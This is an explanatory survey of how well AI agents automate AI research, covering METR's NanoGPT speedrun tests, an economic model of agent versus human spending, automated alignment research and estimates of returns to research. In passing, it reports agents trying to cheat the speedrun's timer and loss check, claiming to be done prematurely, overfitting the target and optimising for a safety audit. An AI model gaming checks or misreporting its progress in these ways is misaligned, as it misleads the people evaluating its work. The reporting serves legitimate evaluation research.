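Trying an idea at full scale is cheap in this contest. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that three hours on a machine with eight H100s cost him about $73, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). At that price, an 85-second run costs less than 60 cents. By contrast, METR notes that a lab may need to spend millions of dollars on training to see how well a new pretraining method works on a frontier model. Thirty failed ideas take a speedrun contributor about three days. At $100,000 per test, they would also cost a lab $3 million.

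Each record also makes the next one faster to test. When training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, contributors could run twice as many full tests in an hour, which would partly compensate for a shortage of good ideas. At a frontier lab, where models keep growing, each improvement could require more compute even if ideas were no harder to think of. The speedrun is more comparable to lab work that takes little compute to check, which METR expects to include some improvements to post-training and to the efficiency of running models.

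The speedrun's improvements are closer to what labs want than its focus on training time might suggest. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all the gain came from reducing the number of calculations needed for training. Running calculations faster on the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The gains were only slightly smaller on a model with 1.5 billion parameters than on the one with 124 million. Karpathy credits the speedrun with many improvements to *nanochat*.

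But the contest excludes some of the most valuable kinds of research. Contestants can't look for better data, which may have accounted for much of the progress since GPT-2. They also have no reason to prefer methods whose benefits grow with model size, although these have historically produced the largest gains in training efficiency. None of the speedrun's improvements is clearly of this kind, and Jordan doubts that some of them will work on larger models. A lab looking for such methods might pay more or less than $2,500 per 1% improvement, and it is hard to tell which from the speedrun.

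## Where AI research agents stop improving

In the later part of the NanoGPT speedrun, people paid about the same for each further 1% cut in training time. AI agents, by contrast, tend to find some improvements quickly and cheaply, after which more spending achieves little. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, describes the extreme case, in which agents either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between.

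### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to a program to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. Agents pick faster for the same money but reach only the low ones. "Low" means only that an agent can find the apple, so it may be one that people have missed for years. In the notation used here, their equation is:

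remaining = e^(−p·y) × [q × e^(−a·x) + (1−q)]

The left side is the share of improvements that nobody has found yet. Spending on agents is x, spending on people is y, and q is the share of improvements that agents can find. The rates a and p determine how quickly a dollar spent on agents or people, respectively, finds the improvements each can find. Each dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of whatever is left. Spending on agents shrinks only the first term in the square brackets, so agents working alone can never reduce the unfound share below 1−q.

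Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the improvements, that $1,000 of human work finds about 5% of those left, and that agents find the ones within their reach ten times as fast. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model works:

| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12% | 5% |
| $2,700 | 22% | 13% |
| $6,900 | 29% | 29% |
| $13,800 | 30% | 50% |

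An AI agent and a human researcher achieve equal results with $6,900 each. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon. The agent achieves more with smaller budgets, and the human achieves more with larger ones. A second agent with the same budget adds about one percentage point because it searches branches that the first has nearly exhausted, while a second $6,900 of human work adds about 20 points.

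A lab that can use both should start with agents and switch to people once the next dollar brings more from people. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the amount to spend on agents:

x* = (1/a) × ln[q(a−p) / ((1−q)p)]

In the example, x* is about $2,700, well below the horizon. At that point the agents have found 22% of the improvements. Finding the same improvements with human work would have cost about $5,000, so the lab has saved $2,300. If it kept using agents up to the horizon, it would lose that saving.

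Spending on people, y, does not appear in this formula because people pick high and low apples at the same rate, which leaves the mix unchanged. The model therefore predicts that an agent's horizon depends on how much work agents have already done on a program, but not on how much people have done. In the example, an identical agent that started after the first $2,700 of agent work would have a horizon of zero.

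When a company releases a better model, q rises. The new agents quickly make the improvements that have just come within reach, then stall too. Meanwhile, people keep removing the same percentage of the remainder per dollar. Each release therefore brings a jump and then a plateau, whereas a lasting rise in researcher uplift would make progress permanently faster. Cunningham and Shetty don't expect such clear steps in practice, because companies release models often, human discoveries open up new work for agents, and AI also helps people with their own research.

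A company can gain a great deal from agents even if its budget for them is small and the marginal return is poor. Cunningham shows that if a company spends on agents until the last dollar returns exactly a dollar of value, its spending as a share of the total value it gets equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending. For example, if a 1% increase in spending would raise value by only 0.2%, the company has received an average of five dollars of value for each dollar spent, although the last dollar returned only one.

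It is much less certain how far agents can get before improvements become too hard for them to find. On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty value the optimisations that agents could find in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. They also leave limits on compute out of their model and assume that finding one improvement does not change the chance of finding another.

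### RE-Bench in 2024

RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in November 2024, provided early evidence that human experts overtake AI agents when both have more time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The longest budgets were totals over several separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted.

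These scores come from models that are long obsolete and from tasks with a lot of room for improvement. Agents that do well on such tasks may still be unable to improve code that experts have tuned for years.

### METR's agents on the speedrun

METR, where Cunningham and Shetty work, tested this in July 2026 by having agents based on six models try to beat record 78 of the NanoGPT speedrun, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model use and chips over five days, with access to 32 H100 chips, enough for four full-scale runs at once. METR's software prompted the agents to keep going, because they often say they have finished before trying very hard.

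METR took the timer and the loss calculation out of the code that agents could edit, because agents had tried to cheat in early versions of the test. It also set aside earlier runs that started from record 12, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed knowledge of them.

Most of the apparent progress by the weaker models was luck. When METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found real improvements of about 1.5% and 1%, each worth roughly one or two human records. METR estimates that a 1% improvement by people costs $2,500, so people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

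The expenditure horizons ranged from zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. METR concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun, where people have put in about $250,000 worth of labour. Record 78 already included some work by agents, and in the apple-picking model that work would shorten the horizons of later agents.

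METR describes the agents' curves as L-shaped, as the model predicts. But it also reports that newer AI models gained a roughly constant amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Those returns diminish steeply but don't reach a limit. The runs are therefore stronger evidence that agents fall behind people than that agents eventually stop improving.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, mostly combinations of a few settings, such as how long to train and how often to check the loss. Opus 4.8 also tried dozens of settings after the last change it kept. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the results for METR and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for improving other models than typical human contributions.

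He would still have accepted about 70% of the ideas. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which saved 0.4%. The agent had found a delay there by studying the timing of individual training steps. Opus 4.8's best idea was to give a larger share of the training steps to the final stage, where the model sees longer texts, which cut about 60 steps. He rejected changes that fitted the target too closely, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. The acceptable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain, or roughly 0.9%, and half of GPT-5.5's, or roughly 0.5%.

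Agents had also contributed to a few official records before METR's test. Cunningham and Shetty examine two of these contributions, which used standard programming techniques to cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The Muon optimiser had cut it by 21%, but that was much earlier, when larger gains were easier to find.

### How firm the horizons are

The horizons depend heavily on what a 1% gain costs people, which METR could estimate only roughly. It recalculated them for a lower and a higher cost:

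| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, they overtake the agents almost immediately, and GPT-5.5 has a slightly longer horizon than Opus 4.8. If they need $10,000, Opus 4.8 would match them up to a budget larger than the one METR gave it. That figure presumably assumes the agent would have found nothing more after its budget ran out. All the figures include the gains the maintainer would have rejected.

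METR also considers its set-up inefficient. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran many unnecessary ones because they had constant access to so many chips. However, this waste has little effect on the horizons. If Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5% improvement at no cost, people would still have caught up after spending $3,750, so the horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,750. Raising it much further would require the agent to find more improvements, and METR thinks a better set-up is unlikely to help it do that.

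*Prime Agent* (2026) offers some support for that view. It tests each of three models with two sets of agent software on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The choice of software mattered little compared with the noise between runs, but that noise would also make a moderate difference hard to detect.

More time helped the strongest agents in that version of the contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result after 24 hours and at the end of its run. Anthropic's Fable 5 needed 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days. The published percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps, so the agent saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the rest of the run. Its daily gain fell by almost 90%, but half of the total gain came after the first day. Sonnet 5, a weaker model, saved 170 steps on the first day and only 15 on the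 second.

METR's agents had to beat a program that contestants had improved 77 times, whereas Fable 5 started from a recipe well behind the best human result and still did not match it.

### From 3 times to 52 times faster

Anthropic's best-known result comes from a task with even more room for improvement. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

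Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is and doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. It considers the comparison between models more informative. The experiments are also cheap because, according to Prime Intellect, the task runs on an ordinary computer processor and needs no AI chips.

The 52-fold speed-up and the 1.5% gain on the speedrun may represent similar amounts of human working time. A person would take 11 to 23 hours to reach a 52-fold speed-up if they could keep multiplying the speed by 4 every four to eight hours. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 on the speedrun equals 22 hours. The 11-to-23-hour estimate is probably too low, since a person would slow down once the obvious inefficiencies were gone. The two results also come from different models. But the comparison shows how an agent with a similar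 reach could produce a huge gain on rough code and a tiny one on highly tuned code, as the apple-picking model predicts.

Agents have also improved code that large companies use. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's AlphaEvolve (2025), a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It made an important piece of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power through better scheduling. Computers can automatically measure the results on both problems, and even a small percentage of Google's computing power is worth a lot.

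### Automated alignment researchers

Agents also achieved a strong result in research on making AI models behave safely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of the user, in small models. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on several benchmarks. They could work for up to 48 hours and read each other's results.

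Scores rose on all ten problems, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat their comparison of agents with human researchers as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of roughly 150, so its score partly reflects luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the researchers. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run,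 not counting chips, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Human guidance did not help the agents get further either. The company launched 30 runs that each began from one researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. Sharing results may matter more. The five agents working on flattery closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's findings and 17.1% when they could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

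Chen and colleagues then tried a larger target, using an agent based on Sonnet 5 to prepare training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on a safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The agent had optimised for this audit, so the result doesn't establish that it could replace the full safety training.

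### When the question has no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions without a score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas language models can adopt and the other on detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Agents based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for chips to write papers good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results.

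The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow, though they found a few minor results interesting.

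One agent spent just over a third of its budget for model use and the other spent about 40%. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, usually because a small, weak test had failed. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts for many of the same reasons that the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never rethought their projects.

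Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Their evidence is still thin, since it covers only two papers. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most of that work consists of improving measurable scores, their result matters less for labs than the results on the speedrun and Anthropic's tasks.

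### What separates the tasks

Agents did best where they could get a reliable score within minutes. The alignment agents could try about 150 methods per problem because each took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works for days, since each test of a fix would take much longer. Pretraining changes that a lab has to test at scale pose a similar problem.

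A score helps agents less when they mistake noise for progress, because they can then spend much of their budget refining changes that never helped. *Open-Endedness Bench* (October 2026) examines the logs of earlier agent runs, including 310 experiments from eight runs on the NanoGPT speedrun. Only 16% of the experiments that agents interpreted as improvements had beaten the best result so far in that run, but the agents based later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements. In a chip design task, the corresponding figures were 29% and 52%.

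How much agents can improve on existing work also depends on its quality. Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's researchers in most cases where they had taken a detour. Anthropic also tested its models on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. Agents that improve on mistakes or rough code may therefore add little to good decisions or highly tuned code.

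It is less clear whether agents stall because they run out of different ideas. In *Athanor* (2026), agents completed an entire post-training project for about $12,000 in chip time and model use, and their clearest remaining limit was a lack of diverse ideas. Chen and colleagues, however, found no link between the variety of methods that agents tried and how well they performed. In their runs on flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and scores kept rising. These runs lasted two days at most, so the agents may not have had time to exhaust that approach.

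When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough, the agents did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate safety audit, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery. Agents can therefore leave their usual approach when required to, although the new one may not be better.

A two-day test can miss problems that arise in longer projects. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent through hundreds of experiments over several weeks. The agent's progress repeatedly levelled off. It became more cautious after bold ideas failed, and it carried decisions from small models over to larger ones. Although this is only one agent, the results suggest that some plateaus come from how an agent searches rather than from a lack of improvements within its reach.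 *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which sets agents nine different efficiency goals for language models, found that an agent's progress depends on its budget and on the earlier research it can see. Discoveries made for one goal could serve as starting points for another, so an agent's work may still be useful after it stalls.

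## Whether AI ideas are getting harder to find

The speedrun covers two years of work on one small program, and the tests of AI agents cover days or weeks. Economists have studied the same question over decades and across whole industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the speed of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it.

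### Research productivity in computer chips

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity like this:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up that pace from the early 1970s into the 2010s, but by the end it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

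A chart of transistor counts doesn't show this decline, because the industry's research workforce grew fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If the workforce had stayed at its early-1970s size, progress would have slowed.

Some of the fall in productivity may have other causes. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in researchers raises the pace of progress only 4.2-fold at any given state of knowledge. Duplicated work would then account for a 4.2-fold fall in productivity, and harder ideas for the remaining factor of 4.2. Bloom and colleagues also measure research effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, and *Estimating Idea Production* notes that this may not allow for new recruits being less productive than the average researcher.

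Ideas can get harder to find even when returns to research (r) are high. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over about four decades, doubling roughly every ten years. The number of transistors doubled five times per decade, so r was about 5. If λ was 1, β was about 0.2, which is small but still above zero, meaning that ideas were getting harder to find.

### How to estimate r for software

*Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, surveys the methods for estimating r and applies them to the whole US economy, computer chess and other software. All of them need a measure of output, such as training efficiency, and a measure of input, such as the number of researchers. The simplest method, which Bloom and colleagues use, divides one growth rate by the other:

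r ≈ g_A / g_E

Here g_A is the growth rate of software quality and g_E is the growth rate of research effort. The method gives the right answer only if progress is steady. According to the standard equation, the growth rate of software quality changes over time as follows:

yearly change in ln g_A = λ × g_E − β × g_A

When progress is steady, the left side is zero and g_A/g_E equals λ/β. When progress is speeding up, the left side is positive and the simple method underestimates r. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1. If a field's effort has long grown at 20% a year and suddenly starts to grow at 85%, the simple method would give an r of 0.24 at first and only about 0.5 after three years. Staff and compute at AI labs have grown very fast since late 2022, so this error could be large.

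Researchers with a longer data series can use regression to find the λ and β that best fit all the years. They can also model random jumps in progress and choose the parameters that make the observed history most likely. When data are scarce, a Bayesian method starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the available data.

None of these methods settles what to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but couldn't work out which research to count, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. A broad measure of input may include irrelevant work, and a narrow one may leave out important contributors. In a new field, the narrow measure can also grow much faster because it starts from a smaller base, which makes r look lower.

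Economists often can't show from the data that research effort affects progress. Erdil and colleagues say that any measure of input should at least fit the data better than a model in which λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect. In many practical cases, no measure does significantly better. Research may still matter in these cases, because a steady trend in output fits about equally well with any smoothly growing input.

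Computer chess offers unusually good data because developers have updated the program Stockfish frequently since 2013, and anyone can measure how much less computing time each version needs to play as well as an earlier one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists the resulting estimate of r as 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. However, Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks, which makes it harder to tell how much the many smaller improvements contributed.

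### Ho and Whitfill's estimates for AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI research. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software improves in each field, and input by counting papers in OpenAlex, a public research database. Their count for language models, for example, covers papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. They counted papers because more productive researchers publish more of them. Chan and colleagues, however, describe the input as the number of different authors.

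The results are:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

If the model and its starting assumptions are right, each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true r. Automated research could keep accelerating by itself only if r is above 1, and two of the three intervals include values below that. The interval for reinforcement learning is so wide that it barely narrows down r. At an r of 0.38, researchers need about six times the cumulative effort to double the quality of their software, while at 2.71 they need only 29% more.

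The separate values of λ and β are even less certain. The average λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use comes from these three fields, and the average β is 1.01. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which conflicts with the evidence of duplication from other fields. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They think the data are too limited to estimate the two parameters separately, but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

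These estimates use only an average growth rate for each field's output, not a history of faster and slower years. A steady growth rate can at best reveal the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits it exactly as well as a λ of 0.35 with a β of 0.25. With constant effort, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate in the first case but cuts it by only 16% in the second. So even if r is about right, the estimates can't show how quickly AI ideas are getting harder to find.

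*Estimating Idea Production* cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira, which found that, outside AI, the returns from a growing stock of ideas diminish only weakly. METR's data on the NanoGPT speedrun also pointed to a low β, close to zero, but they cover only one doubling of speed. Neither result rules out a β of 0.25 for AI, and both are hard to reconcile with a β of 1.

### A second estimate from OpenAI's own resources

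Papers are a poor measure of what happens inside an AI lab, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from the staff and compute of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Assuming steady progress, they used this formula:

r = g_A / [ε × g_K + (1−ε) × g_L]

The yearly logarithmic growth rates of compute, staff and training efficiency are g_K, g_L and g_A. Their estimated values are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, which means that each year compute grew about 3.7-fold, staff 2.3-fold and training efficiency threefold. The weight on compute, ε, is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when compute rises by 1%.

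To choose ε, Ho and Whitfill looked at how OpenAI divided its research budget, assuming that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to its usefulness. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. Its share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, adds their equity, and includes a broader range of research spending. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67%.

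With these numbers, research effort grows at a rate of 1.15 and r is about 0.96, half of their central estimate for language models, although both estimates describe much the same technology. The difference comes mainly from the input, since OpenAI's resources grew much faster than research effort in the field as a whole probably did.

### Errors that make r too high

Omitting compute is the clearest source of error in estimates that count only people. Training efficiency improved while labs were both hiring researchers and buying chips to test their ideas, so an estimate that leaves out the chips overstates how much the researchers contributed to that improvement.

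OpenAI's figures show how large this error could be. Dividing the growth of training efficiency by the growth of staff alone gives an r of 1.29. But if compute has a weight of 67% and labour 33%, the return to labour with the number of chips fixed is only a third of 0.96, or 0.32.

Ho and Whitfill suggest the same correction for the estimates that use papers. Dividing them by three brings every central estimate below 1, with language models at 0.63 and computer vision at 0.42. These corrected estimates may still be too high, because dividing by three treats the number of papers as a measure of staff and compute together. If papers grew only as fast as staff, OpenAI's figures would imply dividing by about four.

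The correction depends heavily on ε, which nobody has measured directly. The formula that Kwa took from Ryan Greenblatt gives compute a weight of 0.45, which makes the return to labour alone 0.57 instead of 0.32. Both figures would be too high if labour could not replace compute at all, as in one of the two models that Whitfill and Wu tested.

Compute growth may also have helped because some improvements are valuable only at a large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves a great deal of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. As labs moved to larger runs, the measured benefit of such a design rose without any new discovery.

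In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained older models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier-sized models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else, or 9% a year over 11 years.

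The 9% is better understood as a lower limit on how much a lab with a fixed number of chips could improve each year. Such a lab would still have the chips it had bought, and a new design that works well at that scale would help it immediately. It would lose only the extra benefit that comes from moving to larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues' result still suggests that much of past software progress depended on growing compute, and that estimates of r from that period are too high for a future in which compute stays fixed.

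### Errors that make r too low

Most estimates measure only how efficiently labs carry out pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. They leave out post-training and better software for using the finished model. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic has informally estimated that these add a threefold gain in efficiency each year, on top of a threefold gain in pretraining.

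Including gains from post-training would double g_A and therefore r. In the calculation for OpenAI, r would rise from 0.96 to 1.91. Including them makes sense there because OpenAI's staff count covers people who work on post-training as well as pretraining. But Anthropic's figure is informal, and a new ability, such as tool use, is hard to express as a saving in training compute.

An estimate that counts only one lab's resources also leaves out research done elsewhere. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, where compute and staff have probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. If this outside work should be counted, total research effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, and the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill caution that ideas from outside the major labs may be less useful because they often fail at the scale of frontier models.

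Which staff are counted can matter more than any other correction. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff grow by about 23% a year across the whole sector, but 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI. Dividing the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency by sector-wide staff growth gives an r of about 5, compared with 1.3 for OpenAI's staff. The value of 5 is surely too high for labour alone, since the calculation leaves out compute, but there is no obvious rule for where to draw the line between the two groups.

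Headcounts may also exaggerate the growth in a lab's research labour, because a lab that more than doubles its staff every year may have to hire less experienced people. If so, the same progress came from a smaller increase in effort, and r is higher than an estimate based on headcount. Tadepalli questions the idea of adding researchers up, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

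The number of papers could understate or overstate how fast research effort grew. A search for papers on natural language processing misses work on residual connections, a technique that language models borrowed from computer vision. If research in such neighbouring fields grew faster than research on language, the estimated r is too high, and if it grew more slowly, the estimate is too low. The count also misses work that companies keep secret. If secret work has grown faster than published work, the estimated r is again too high.

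These errors partly cancel out. Starting from OpenAI's figures, the first correction is to include post-training, which doubles r. The second is to keep only the return to labour, because the question is what happens when the number of chips is fixed. After both corrections, r is about 0.6 with a weight of 0.67 on compute, and about 1.15 with a weight of 0.45. This calculation leaves out outside research and the effects of scale, which push in opposite directions. The range includes 1, so even fairly reasonable corrections don't establish whether r is above or below 1. They suggest, however, that the central estimate of 1.89 for language models is too high as a measure of the return to labour alone.

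### How fast efficiency is growing

The numerator of r is as uncertain as the denominator. Tadepalli collects four estimates of how much less compute AI needs each year for the same performance. The first covers language-model pretraining and uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The second covers computer vision and measures the compute needed to recognise images in the ImageNet collection. The third measures the cost of running a model rather than training it, using prices for openly available models that reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The fourth, 9% a year, excludes scale-dependent changes.

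The table also includes the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. It shows each growth rate divided separately by the growth of lab staff, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86, and by the combined growth of staff and compute, which is 1.15.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
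|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, without scale-dependent changes | 1.09 times | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Computer vision | 2.5 times | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Pretraining, all changes | 2.7 times | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Running a finished model | 3.2 times | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Training efficiency, doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 2.15 | 1.61 |

The estimates of r differ about twentyfold, or twofold without the first row, which is a lower limit. Each estimate is also uncertain. The central estimate is that the compute needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If only staff count as research input, that interval alone allows an r between 0.68 and 2.15.

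The growth rates also come from different periods. The pretraining estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff growth data are mostly from after late 2022. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, the table divides earlier progress by later, faster hiring, which makes r too low. The estimate for running a finished model avoids most of this problem because it covers April 2024 to November 2025, but it depends on a small number of models over a short time.

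Running costs may be more relevant than training costs to a lab that relies on AI researchers, because lowering them lets the lab run more of these researchers on the same chips. However, prices are an imperfect guide. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. These falls partly reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and labs using more compute to train small models so that they will be cheap to run. The estimate of 3.2 times adjusts for cheaper hardware but has a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

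Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate from running costs and a sixth to each of the other three. This produces an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year and an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In his simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether automated research could sustain its own acceleration, compared with 11% for knowing the true growth of research staff.

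Other published estimates of r are similar. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these estimates rely on a small number of efficiency studies, and errors in those studies would affect them all. The central value of 1.2 and one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates also both come from computer vision.

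### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on the existing data would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. A lab could train models with an old and a new algorithm, each on an old and a new dataset, and compare the four results. Past estimates combine the two effects because researchers analysing published models can't choose which data each model used.

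How much progress has come from data affects forecasts because AI systems may be worse at improving data than at improving algorithms, especially if the best data come from human experts. If most progress has come from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a self-sustaining acceleration less likely. They add, however, that AI systems might improve data by filtering out poor examples, checking answers and writing new practice problems. The contribution of data may be large, since a single change of dataset cut training time by 27% on the *nanochat* leaderboard.

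Another experiment would randomly assign different amounts of compute to researchers and measure how much each group improved a model. This would address the main weakness of the historical record, which is that labs with more chips also had more researchers. If teams with four times the compute made 2.5 times as much progress, the weight on compute would be about 0.67, and if they made 1.9 times as much, it would be about 0.45.

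Such an experiment would have to be large because results vary so much between projects. In METR's interviews about the speedrun, the work behind a 1% improvement ranged from 4 to 53 hours. If the teams' results varied as much, a lab would need roughly 75 teams with each budget to distinguish a weight of 0.67 from one of 0.45 with reasonable confidence. The lab could use fewer teams by giving them all the same well-defined problem, but the result would then apply less clearly to other kinds of research.

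Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that help in small training runs still help in large ones. If they usually do, the low estimates of the return to labour are too pessimistic. The full test would require a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford. Smaller tests could still show whether a method's benefit grows or shrinks steadily with scale.

Unlike these experiments, Trammell's proposed test would directly measure λ, the effect of adding researchers, by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents. A lab that measured the effects of adding both researchers and chips could stop relying on the historical growth rate, which can't separate λ from β.

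One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that new experiments would reveal much that existing machine-learning research doesn't already cover. The reader suggested studying what prevents AI systems from doing research on their own, such as their need for large amounts of data and their limited ability to keep learning after training. That would help predict when AI could automate research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards, which depends on the returns to the automated work.

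A more serious objection is that today's agents can't stand in for AI systems that do all the research. Those systems might be better at extrapolating from small experiments, which would lower the weight on compute, and copies of one model might share the same blind spots, which would lower λ. An experiment with today's researchers and agents wouldn't measure either change.

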